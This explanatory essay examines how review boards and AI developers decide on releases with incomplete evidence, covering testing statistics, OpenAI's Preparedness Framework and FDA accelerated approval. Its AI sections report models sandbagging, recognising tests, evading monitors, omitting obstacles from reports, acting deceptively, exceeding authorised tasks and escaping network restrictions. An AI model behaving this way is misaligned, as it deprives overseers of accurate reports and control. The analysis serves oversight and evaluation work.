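The assessor also needs a separate reason to believe the comparison. In the example, the reason is that difficult conditions make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. This is relevant, but relying on it means assuming that the car copes with each kind of difficulty about equally well. If the car handles rain easily but low sun blinds its cameras, summer could be worse even though difficult conditions are less common. The Ariane 5 engineers would presumably have said that the new rocket was no harder on the guidance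 unit than the old one.

### Small losses over many versions

A board that asks only whether each version is about as good as the last may approve small declines that add up to a large one. ContaCT, a program that detects blocked arteries in brain scans, found 87 per cent of the blockages when its manufacturer tested it for approval. Suppose a board let each update lower that rate by up to one percentage point if it raised fewer false alarms or improved in some other way. Ten updates could then lower the detection rate to 77 per cent.

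Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for medical software that changes often. It occurred regularly under simple policies, such as testing each update against the current version at a fixed error rate. Comparing every update with the original version prevents the software from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but a later version can still lose all the improvements made in between.

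Statistical error also accumulates. Suppose a board has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving each of ten releases, and the errors are independent. The chance that it wrongly approves at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40 per cent. After 20 releases it is 64 per cent. This describes the board's whole record only if 5 per cent is the chance of a wrong approval at every release. Usually it is the chance of approving a release *if* the release is unsafe. If only one release in ten is unsafe, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten releases is about 5 per cent.

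To keep the total at 5 per cent when every release might be unsafe, the board could allow only about 0.5 per cent for each. A manufacturer trying to show a failure rate below 0.3 per cent would then need about 1,760 clean trials per release instead of 1,000. The stricter limit won't help if the errors share a cause. When the same test is missing from all ten files, the board may be wrong about every release at once, however strict it is with the tests it does receive.

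Feng and colleagues' stricter policies use alpha-investing, which starts with an allowance for error. Each test of a new version uses some of the allowance, and a successful test restores some. In their simulations, these policies controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful updates. The simulations assumed that the patients and the data source stayed the same, which is seldom true for long in a hospital.

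### Testing until a pass appears

A manufacturer can accumulate error within a single test, not only over ten releases, by deciding when to stop. We saw earlier that an applicant can repeat attempts before a board that forgets its refusals. The same thing can happen even when the board sees every result.

Suppose the board will accept a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. One valid test is 1,000 trials without a failure. Another is about 1,580 trials with no more than one, and so on. For a system that fails exactly 0.3 per cent of the time, which is just too often, each of these tests has a 5 per cent chance of a wrong pass if the manufacturer chooses it in advance. But the manufacturer may start with the first, and carry on to the next whenever a failure spoils it:

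| Failures allowed | Trials | Wrong pass, if chosen in advance | Wrong pass by this point, if the manufacturer carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 1,580 | 5% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 2,100 | 5% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 2,585 | 5% | 10.8% |

The real error rate is more than twice the stated one after four chances, and it keeps rising for as long as the manufacturer may continue. This happens even though nobody has hidden or altered a result, because each new stopping point gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

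Sequential designs correct for this by fixing the stopping points beforehand and making the test at each one harder to pass. The simplest plan would allow a 1.25 per cent chance of error at each of the four tests, so that the total can't exceed 5 per cent. The first test would then require about 1,460 clean trials instead of 1,000. Group-sequential methods, which Feng and colleagues also use, account for the overlap between the tests, so they can be a little less demanding. The manufacturer may still stop early if the results are good, which is often why it checks them early.

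A Bayesian calculation doesn't need this correction, because a given set of successes and failures has the same likelihood ratio whatever made the manufacturer stop testing. But the calculation does need every result. If a manufacturer starts again after each failure and sends the board only the final 1,000 clean trials, neither method will give the right answer.

### Letting use grow with the evidence

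A manufacturer can't easily drive 275 million miles before its first sale. It can instead deploy the system in stages, starting with a few users and adding more as the clean record grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a version called confidence bootstrapping, which calculates at each stage a lower bound on the chance that the system will get through the next period without a failure.

Under the 3/*n* limit, the risk at each stage depends on how fast use expands. After 1,000 clean uses the failure rate could be as high as 0.3 per cent, so another 1,000 uses could bring three failures on average, and another 100 could bring 0.3. Doubling total use at each stage keeps the worst case at three expected failures per stage and reaches a million uses in ten stages. Increasing it by a tenth keeps the worst case at 0.3 but takes 73 stages. A system with a failure rate at the limit would probably fail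 soon, and the harm would be small if the manufacturer withdrew it at the first failure.

The objection is that the public bears the risk while the evidence is weakest. Passengers in the first cars may have agreed to this, but the pedestrians they pass have not. Koopman and Wagner (2020) favour this kind of approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, but acknowledge that the early risk may turn out higher than anyone wanted. They consider this tolerable if expected safety is acceptable at the start and feedback from use will reliably reduce the uncertainty quickly. That is reasonable for accidents that happen one at a time, because delay also leads to deaths if the new cars are safer than human drivers. It is much less reasonable when a single failure could kill thousands of people, because stopping after the first failure would be too late to prevent those deaths.

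Feedback also has to come from the conditions the cars will face. A company will sensibly begin with the easiest ones, such as wide roads in a sunny city, but each expansion brings harder conditions that the clean record doesn't cover. A million miles in Phoenix would be a better reason to add cars there than to put the first car on the road in a Boston winter.

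## How do AI developers decide on each new release?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of that month, and published its safety report on the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November. OpenAI both built these models and decided whether to release them. Arconic could hide a fire test from the BBA because they were separate organisations. An AI developer is both applicant and review body, so its evidence doesn't have to pass between organisations, but the people who assess that evidence also have a stake in the decision.

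Several developers have written policies for these decisions. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds shared features such as a timetable for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy is a useful example because in 2026 the company had to apply it to a model at the highest risk level.

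### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research itself. It focuses on severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development.

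The decision goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and puts the results in a Capabilities Report, with anything that affects how to interpret them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, including tests by outsiders.
3. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report sets out how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, what risk remains and how the evidence is limited.
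4. The group recommends release, further testing or changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board of directors can review it, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI acknowledges that the two reports parallel those in the Responsible Scaling Policy of its rival Anthropic.

The Safety Advisory Group therefore only advises, and the chief executive alone has the power to approve a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the check on the chief executive and can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025).

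Under this arrangement, how the group votes matters less than what information reaches the next reader. The group depends on the reports, the chief executive on the group's recommendation, and the board committee on what it is shown or thinks to ask for. The Navy was in a similar position when it read a summary of Aaron Alexis's arrest. An employee who knows something that the reports omit can find out about the omission by requesting a summary of the results and the recommendation, and can object by reporting a suspected breach of the policy.

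The standard is vague. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework gives no figure for how sure the company must be that they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that without a required level of assurance the framework isn't much of a commitment. Two executives could both follow the policy and still reach opposite decisions from the same Safeguards Report.

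### When OpenAI cannot rule a danger out

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often better at ruling them out than at confirming them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets Californian and European rules, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they were.

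Suppose that 200 of 1,000 new models have a certain dangerous capability. An automated test flags 90 per cent of those that have it and 30 per cent of those that don't:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 180 | 20 |
| Lacks the capability | 240 | 560 |
| Chance that the model has it | 43% | 3% |

A flagged model is more likely to be harmless than dangerous, but a 43 per cent chance of danger is too high to count as ruled out. The cautious rule makes sense because extra safeguards for the 240 harmless models take money and time, while too few for the 180 dangerous ones could do far more harm.

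The 3 per cent figure depends on the test drawing out everything the model can do. If the test caught only half of the dangerous models, an unflagged model would have a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous. OpenAI therefore tests a version that hardly ever refuses a dangerous request, at its most capable settings and with the best available tools. Even then it treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a way to get more out of the model. A model may also sandbag, or perform worse in a test than it would in real conditions. Under the framework, OpenAI then either finds a method that overcomes this or uses a cautious upper estimate.

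Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December 2025 that the company was already assuming that new models could pose a high risk. Once a developer gives every new model the same label as a precaution, the label no longer helps it decide which models to release, and the decision depends entirely on whether the safeguards work.

### What "similarly safe or safer" would have to mean

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI says it must document its assessment of a model's risks in a Model Report, explain why it considers those risks acceptable, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The threshold for harm is lower under the Code than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

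Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under an appendix to the Code.

The last exemption could save a lot of repeated work but, like the "no worse" claim about driverless cars, it is only as reassuring as the evidence about the earlier version. The developer also needs enough tests to notice a difference. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of models that operate a computer, the share of misaligned outcomes, in which the model did something it should not have done, fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Imagine that a later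 model also scores 3.4 per cent. If each model has taken *n* independent tests, the later one could still be worse by about

1.645 × √(2 × 0.034 × 0.966 ÷ *n*)

at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

| Tests of each model | Increase that equal scores could hide | As a share of 3.4 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.2 percentage points | 124% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 percentage points | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 percentage points | 12% |

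A developer that runs 100 tests could find no difference between two models even when one misbehaves twice as often as the other. The developer therefore needs to define "similar" before testing, for example as an increase in misbehavior of no more than a tenth, and run enough tests to detect any larger increase.

More tests will not help if the two models respond to testing differently. Many models can now tell that they are in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Say that each of two models behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test:

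| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it sees no sign of a test | 4% | 6% |
| Share of tests that it recognises | 25% | 50% |
| Measured rate of misbehaviour | 3% | 3% |

The scores are equal, but in real use the newer model would misbehave half as often again.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra make the problem plausible. OpenAI describes the model's tests and safeguards in its public *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognizing that it is being tested. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time and therefore infers that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

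That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a model's awareness of being tested can also distort the result in the other direction. The Ukrainian news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (РБК-Україна) describes OpenAI's research on metagaming, roughly a model's reasoning about how someone is assessing it. Models that did more of this obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. When a model recognises a test, the result is less informative, and the developer may not know which way to correct it.

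Other results would also make it hard to call GPT-6.2 Astra similarly safe. It was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It was less resistant to jailbreaks (tricks to get round a model's restrictions), so OpenAI adjusted its refusals. It was also the first model OpenAI had released at the High threshold for self-improvement. An average over all these results could easily look unchanged, so a new model has to be similarly safe on each serious risk separately. The comparison also needs a fixed reference model to guard against bio-creep.

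### What the record on Astra left open

Developers rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but its written reasoning was harder to monitor when the company tested its ability to evade oversight. Tom's Hardware describes the model recognising that someone was watching and altering its explanations to suit the study. (OpenAI found that it still struggled to hide its reasoning during complex tasks.)

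These two results should be read together because some of the fall in observed violations may be concealment if the chance of observing one has also fallen. A small loss of visibility can't explain the whole fall from 18.8 to 3.4 per cent. If the true rate hadn't changed, a monitor that had caught every violation before would now have to miss more than four in five. But a reader who saw only the better score would be more reassured than the whole record warrants.

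Outsiders also contributed to the record. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for models working covertly against their developers. Apollo's alignment evaluation takes up less than a page, while the chapter on whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning runs to nearly 30. Such a short account gives readers little to check, though its length doesn't show how long Apollo tested or how much access it had. The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to redact or summarise what it publishes, so the public will usually have less information than the Safety Advisory Group.

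According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence about alignment and the weaknesses of each. The first is fixed tests, which can be used to compare generations of models but cover only known problems in selected settings. The second is observation of real use. The third is adversarial audits, in which AI agents search for violations that the other methods miss. An audit's result depends on the auditor's methods, access and resources, and it does not show how often a problem it finds would occur in practice.

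Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains that testers looking for faults deliberately choose hard or suspicious cases, whereas estimating the failure rate requires cases in the proportions that users will present. Zhao cites a classic study of IBM software in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. A hundred of those faults together cause one failure in 50 years, while a single fault that appears every five years causes ten times as many. An audit that found 100 problems might therefore be less worrying than one that found a single common problem, so a release board needs to know how often the problems would occur in use.

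### From Astra to GPT-6.2

In July 2026, OpenAI models evaded the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. On the evening of 6 August, after several days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), but had not yet classified the model. OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements and promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate the model's cyber capabilities before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

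The 2025 framework gave little guidance for this situation. It required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but it did not specify any. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Later in August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was still rewriting it. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

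In early September, OpenAI settled on the Critical classification and released Astra. The system card is dated 3 September, four weeks after the first warning. Nobody could have written detailed safeguards in 2025 for abilities that no model yet had. But when a company revises its standard while a model is waiting for approval, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed the standard so that the model would pass.

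On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training bypassed its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Astra's reviewers could not have known about this, because it happened 17 days after the release. The incident involved a different model, so it may not have been relevant to the decision to release Astra, but it was relevant to how well OpenAI could contain the models it trained next.

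On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company's tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. The model also sometimes described its actions inaccurately and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. By then OpenAI was also under scrutiny because an experimental model had accessed an Australian health system database.

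The shelving of GPT-6.1 is evidence that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI even when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. It is harder to tell how good the results must be for a model to be released. Seven weeks later, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2, which was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This sounds like a milder form of one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 from being released. It may be much milder, and GPT-6.2 may stay within its authorised tasks far better. To find out, an outsider would need all three models' results on the same tests and the score that OpenAI considered good enough.

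### When does a changed model need a new review?

After releasing a model, a developer can train it further, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools without giving it a new name. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every major model the company plans to release. It also applies to a change in how people can use an existing model if the old reports no longer reasonably apply, and to smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides.

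This leaves room for a series of changes that each seem too small to count. A new tool may also matter more than a new model, just as new software on the 737 MAX made errors from an unchanged sensor dangerous. OpenAI's European rules partly address this by calling for a new risk assessment when further training materially changes a model's capabilities, when its use or integration into other systems materially increases the risk, or after a serious incident. Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests to see whether it needs another.

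Zhao distinguishes changes to the service, to its use and to the way people measure it, because each can invalidate a different part of the old evidence. His example is a chatbot that answers customers' billing questions. The company will accept a version only if it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice. It needs about 120 independent, representative conversations with no serious failure to reach that confidence, by the formula for clean records.

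| What changes | Example | Which part of the old evidence is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The service | A new model, filter or set of standing instructions | How the chatbot responds |
| Its use | Customers who write in another language | Whether the 120 conversations are still typical |
| The measurement | A different program to grade the answers | Whether old and new failure rates are comparable |

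A change in how people use a model can substantially change its accuracy, even if the model stays the same. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. If 80 per cent of users' questions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, it will get about 84 per cent of them right. If only 20 per cent resemble the first set, it will get about 62 per cent right. Accuracy measured on the first mix of questions would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model to users who ask the second.

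Running full tests after every small change would be very expensive. Zhao suggests lightweight monitoring between fuller tests and stating in advance which conditions would trigger a reassessment. For this to work, the monitoring has to detect the kind of failure the change might introduce. A count of customer complaints, for example, would miss wrong advice that customers believed.

### Should a developer release on partial evidence?

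Developers can fairly argue that the record will never be complete before release. Some failures are too rare for any affordable test to catch, and others depend on what users think of doing. The Preparedness Framework lists gradual release to wider groups, with careful monitoring for abuse, as a possible safeguard. OpenAI also relies on several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The company has begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It says these requirements slow its releases but give it more confidence in them.

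The layers help less if they tend to fail together. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, independently of the others, only one attack in 1,000 gets through. If a single weakness also defeats all three layers in one attack out of 100, about 11 in 1,000 get through. A model's ability to detect monitoring might be such a weakness, because it could affect both the tests before release and the monitoring afterwards.

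Another argument for release is that a developer that holds back a model may only leave the market to a less careful rival. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

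Critics mainly object to developers making this decision themselves. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for its decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release a potentially dangerous product. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that OpenAI puts growth and speed ahead of safety (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The alleged count of incidents needs to be interpreted as carefully as a count of software faults.

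Self-interest may also shape public rules, since a law that AI companies helped to write could protect them as well as the public. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the industry's safety concerns are sincere. But he added that the large American companies are vulnerable to cheaper competitors and so might benefit from strict rules.

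Like the case for putting driverless cars on the road in stages, the developers' case is strongest for faults that show up one at a time, such as bad billing advice. It is weakest for the large-scale harms that the Preparedness Framework was written to prevent. Most of the evidence about those harms has to be gathered before release, so it matters more who gathers it.

### Evaluators inside the company

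In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. ITPro reports that the evaluators can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, and can talk to the researchers responsible.

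This could fill gaps that a system card can't. Apollo, for example, will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards, that strong tests do not provoke them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. An outsider who can only send questions to a finished model has almost no way to check the first and third claims.

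The terms also address the ambiguity of silence. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Readers will then know that there is a gap and roughly where it is. The BBA's reviewers never recorded this about Arconic.

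thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September. It also describes them as a first phase, so the access may widen.

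Time is another limit. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. The system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 came out eleven weeks apart, and at that pace OpenAI would release at least one more model before Apollo finished. Findings about how the company trains and monitors its models should stay useful longer than findings about any one model.

OpenAI chose the evaluators, and it will still make the decision itself, informed by their reports. Californian and European rules already lead it to document its safety procedures and report on its models. A law that also required independent audits could stop a company from ending outside evaluations when the findings became inconvenient. How much such a law added would depend on whether the auditors could choose what to examine and whether the audit had to be finished before the release.

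## What should a board do about missing evidence?

A board that finds a gap in the record can approve anyway, approve on conditions, wait for the evidence or refuse. The best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, what would be lost by waiting, and whether the missing evidence could change the decision. Decision theorists use the term "value of information" for the benefit of finding something out before deciding.

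### When a test is worth the wait

Suppose releasing a safe system brings a gain of 10, releasing an unsafe one brings a loss of 100, and refusing brings neither. The delay from running a test brings a loss of 1. The test catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems and wrongly fails 10 per cent of safe ones.

If the system has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, releasing it now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

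so without a test the board should refuse. Testing first, and releasing only if the system passes, is worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 − 1 = 5.1

Releasing and refusing are equally good when a system has a 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent, chance of being unsafe. A test is useful only if some result would move the chance across that threshold and so change the board's decision. Suppose the chance is 1 per cent before testing. Of 10,000 such systems, 80 unsafe ones and 990 safe ones would fail the test, so a system that failed would have a 7.5 per cent chance of being unsafe. That is still below 9.1 per cent, so the board should release the system whatever the result, and delaying the decision for the test would gain nothing.

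| Chance that the system is unsafe | Release now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 7.7 | Release |
| 5% | 4.5 | 6.6 | Test |
| 10% | −1 | 5.1 | Test |
| 30% | −23 | −0.7 | Refuse |

With these figures, the test is worth the delay when the chance is between about 2.5 and 28 per cent. Outside that range, a board that insists on a complete file wastes time.

A board may have no good reason to start from a 1 per cent chance just because four earlier boards approved the system. If it assumes 1 per cent and the true chance is 10 per cent, releasing the system without the test loses 6.1. If it assumes 10 per cent and the true chance is 1 per cent, testing and following the result loses only 1.2. A board that isn't sure which figure is right should therefore test.

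Testing is also more worthwhile when the decision will be repeated. At a 2 per cent chance, the test improves the decision by about 0.6, which is less than its cost of 1. But if the result will still hold at the next renewal, with the same amount at stake, the test improves the two decisions by a total of about 1.2. A board that weighs each renewal separately could put off the test for ever, because each postponement would look correct.

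### Approving while the test runs

Conditional approval lets a system be used within limits on scope or time until specified missing evidence arrives. People get the system's benefits without waiting for the evidence, but they are exposed to its harms in the meantime. In the example with a 10 per cent chance, suppose that benefits and harms build up steadily and that the board withdraws any system that fails. If the result arrives after a tenth of the system's useful life, conditional approval is worth 5.4, slightly more than testing first. If it arrives after three tenths, the value falls to 4.0. If it never arrives, the value is −1, the same as releasing the system without testing.

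Conditional approval is better than waiting here only if the result comes within about the first 14 per cent of the system's life. Like staged deployment, it is a poor choice for a system that could do all its harm at once.

### How accelerated drug approval has worked

The FDA has approved hundreds of drugs this way since 1992. Under accelerated approval, a drug for a serious disease can go on sale because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour shrinkage that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The manufacturer must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the scheme to the HIV/AIDS crisis, when patients were waiting years for treatments.

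The FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. It had converted half of them to ordinary approval, in a median of 3.2 years, and 12 per cent had ended in withdrawal. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the health department's inspector general counted 104 approvals with unfinished trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four were between five and nearly 12 years late. The public health insurers Medicare and Medicaid had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

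Conversion to ordinary approval did not always mean that the missing evidence had arrived. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer uses that had had at least five years for their trials:

| Outcome | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to ordinary approval | 29 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still in trials, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit, so the FDA must have converted at least nine that had not. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* looked at a different group of 38 drugs and found that for 23, every confirmatory trial used a surrogate as its main measure. A trial that measures a surrogate again may not settle whether the drug has a clinical benefit, which is the question that made the approval conditional. However, a later surrogate can be better evidence than an earlier one,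 and survival is hard to interpret when patients go on to other treatments.

RAPS's *Study*, an article from a society of regulatory professionals, reports a more favourable figure, with companies having completed 76 of 88 trials they owed on drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. Some of these trials were attached to other kinds of approval, so the figure doesn't show how well accelerated approval works.

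*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually gained ordinary approval. Uses with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to gain it, and those with high benefit in the confirmatory trial took less time. This suggests that a board should be less confident in an approval when the promised evidence is overdue. Because the comparison includes only drugs that succeeded, it can't show how often a late trial means a failed drug.

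### What the 2022 law changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over these trials. Under the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, the agency must now set the conditions for a required trial by the date of approval, and may require the trial to be under way before then. It can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to confirm the benefit, the drug is "not shown to be safe or effective" based on other evidence, or the company promotes it misleadingly. Another part of the U.S. Code requires companies to report their progress every 180 days and the FDA to publish what they report.

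The timing of the trial matters because patients have little reason to risk a placebo once they can get the drug from their doctor. FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft guidance document, therefore counts a trial as under way only if patients have begun to enrol, the completion date is realistic, and progress so far makes that date credible. The FDA does not intend to approve a drug until any required trial is under way. Another draft, from December 2024, covers accelerated approval as a whole, and Clinical Leader (2026) reported in May that the agency had still not published a final version.

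Companies seem to have responded. Of 11 new drugs and biological products that received accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had a confirmatory study under way or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes*. But Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found that 24 trial requirements were still overdue in January 2026, seven of them by more than a year and half by less than about five months. The 24 can't be compared directly with the inspector general's 35, which is a count of drug applications.

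Withdrawals have become more common too. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since. The law doesn't explain the whole increase, because HHS OIG found that half of all withdrawals up to its 2022 review had happened since January 2021, before Congress acted. The new procedure may have shortened disputes, but only one has gone through it. Of the three withdrawals that companies have formally contested, two took 11 and 30 months under the old rules, and one took seven months under the new ones.

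The scheme can work as intended. On 30 September 2026 the FDA withdrew one use of the lung cancer drug Zepzelca after a confirmatory trial failed to show longer survival, as Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*. A separate approved use remained. But withdrawal can take years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* covers drugs first tested without a comparison group and reports that 23 withdrawn cancer uses had been on the market for an average of five years.

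### Writing down what is missing

A board that expects to decide again should list every gap it can find, with the reason for it and the name of whoever holds the evidence. The reason matters because it determines what the board should do next:

| Why the evidence is missing | Example | What the board can do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant won't send it | Arconic's fire ratings | Set a deadline, then suspend or refuse |
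| Another organisation hasn't sent it | Police evidence about Worboys | Demand it from the holder and adjourn briefly |
| Nobody has gathered it | A device never tested in children | Leave that use out of the approval until someone runs the test |
| Nobody can gather it yet | A trial that needs an outbreak of disease | Decide on the present odds, and reopen when the outbreak comes |

The FDA's draft guidance makes a similar distinction. The agency may let a company start its trial after approval if the trial depends on an outbreak that hasn't happened, or if very few people have the disease. But it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial could never be done, according to RAPS. A board can infer something about a result that an applicant refuses to send, as the earlier arithmetic on silence showed, but nothing from the absence of a result the applicant could not have obtained.

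In the case of the Grenfell cladding, such a list would in 2015 have forced the BBA to record the twelve unanswered requests. In 2008 the BBA didn't know that a cassette test existed, so it could have listed the gap only by going through everything the certificate would permit and checking which test covered each item. That is probably the best way to compile the list, though it won't catch everything, such as an unreported suspicion held by a doctor at another hospital.

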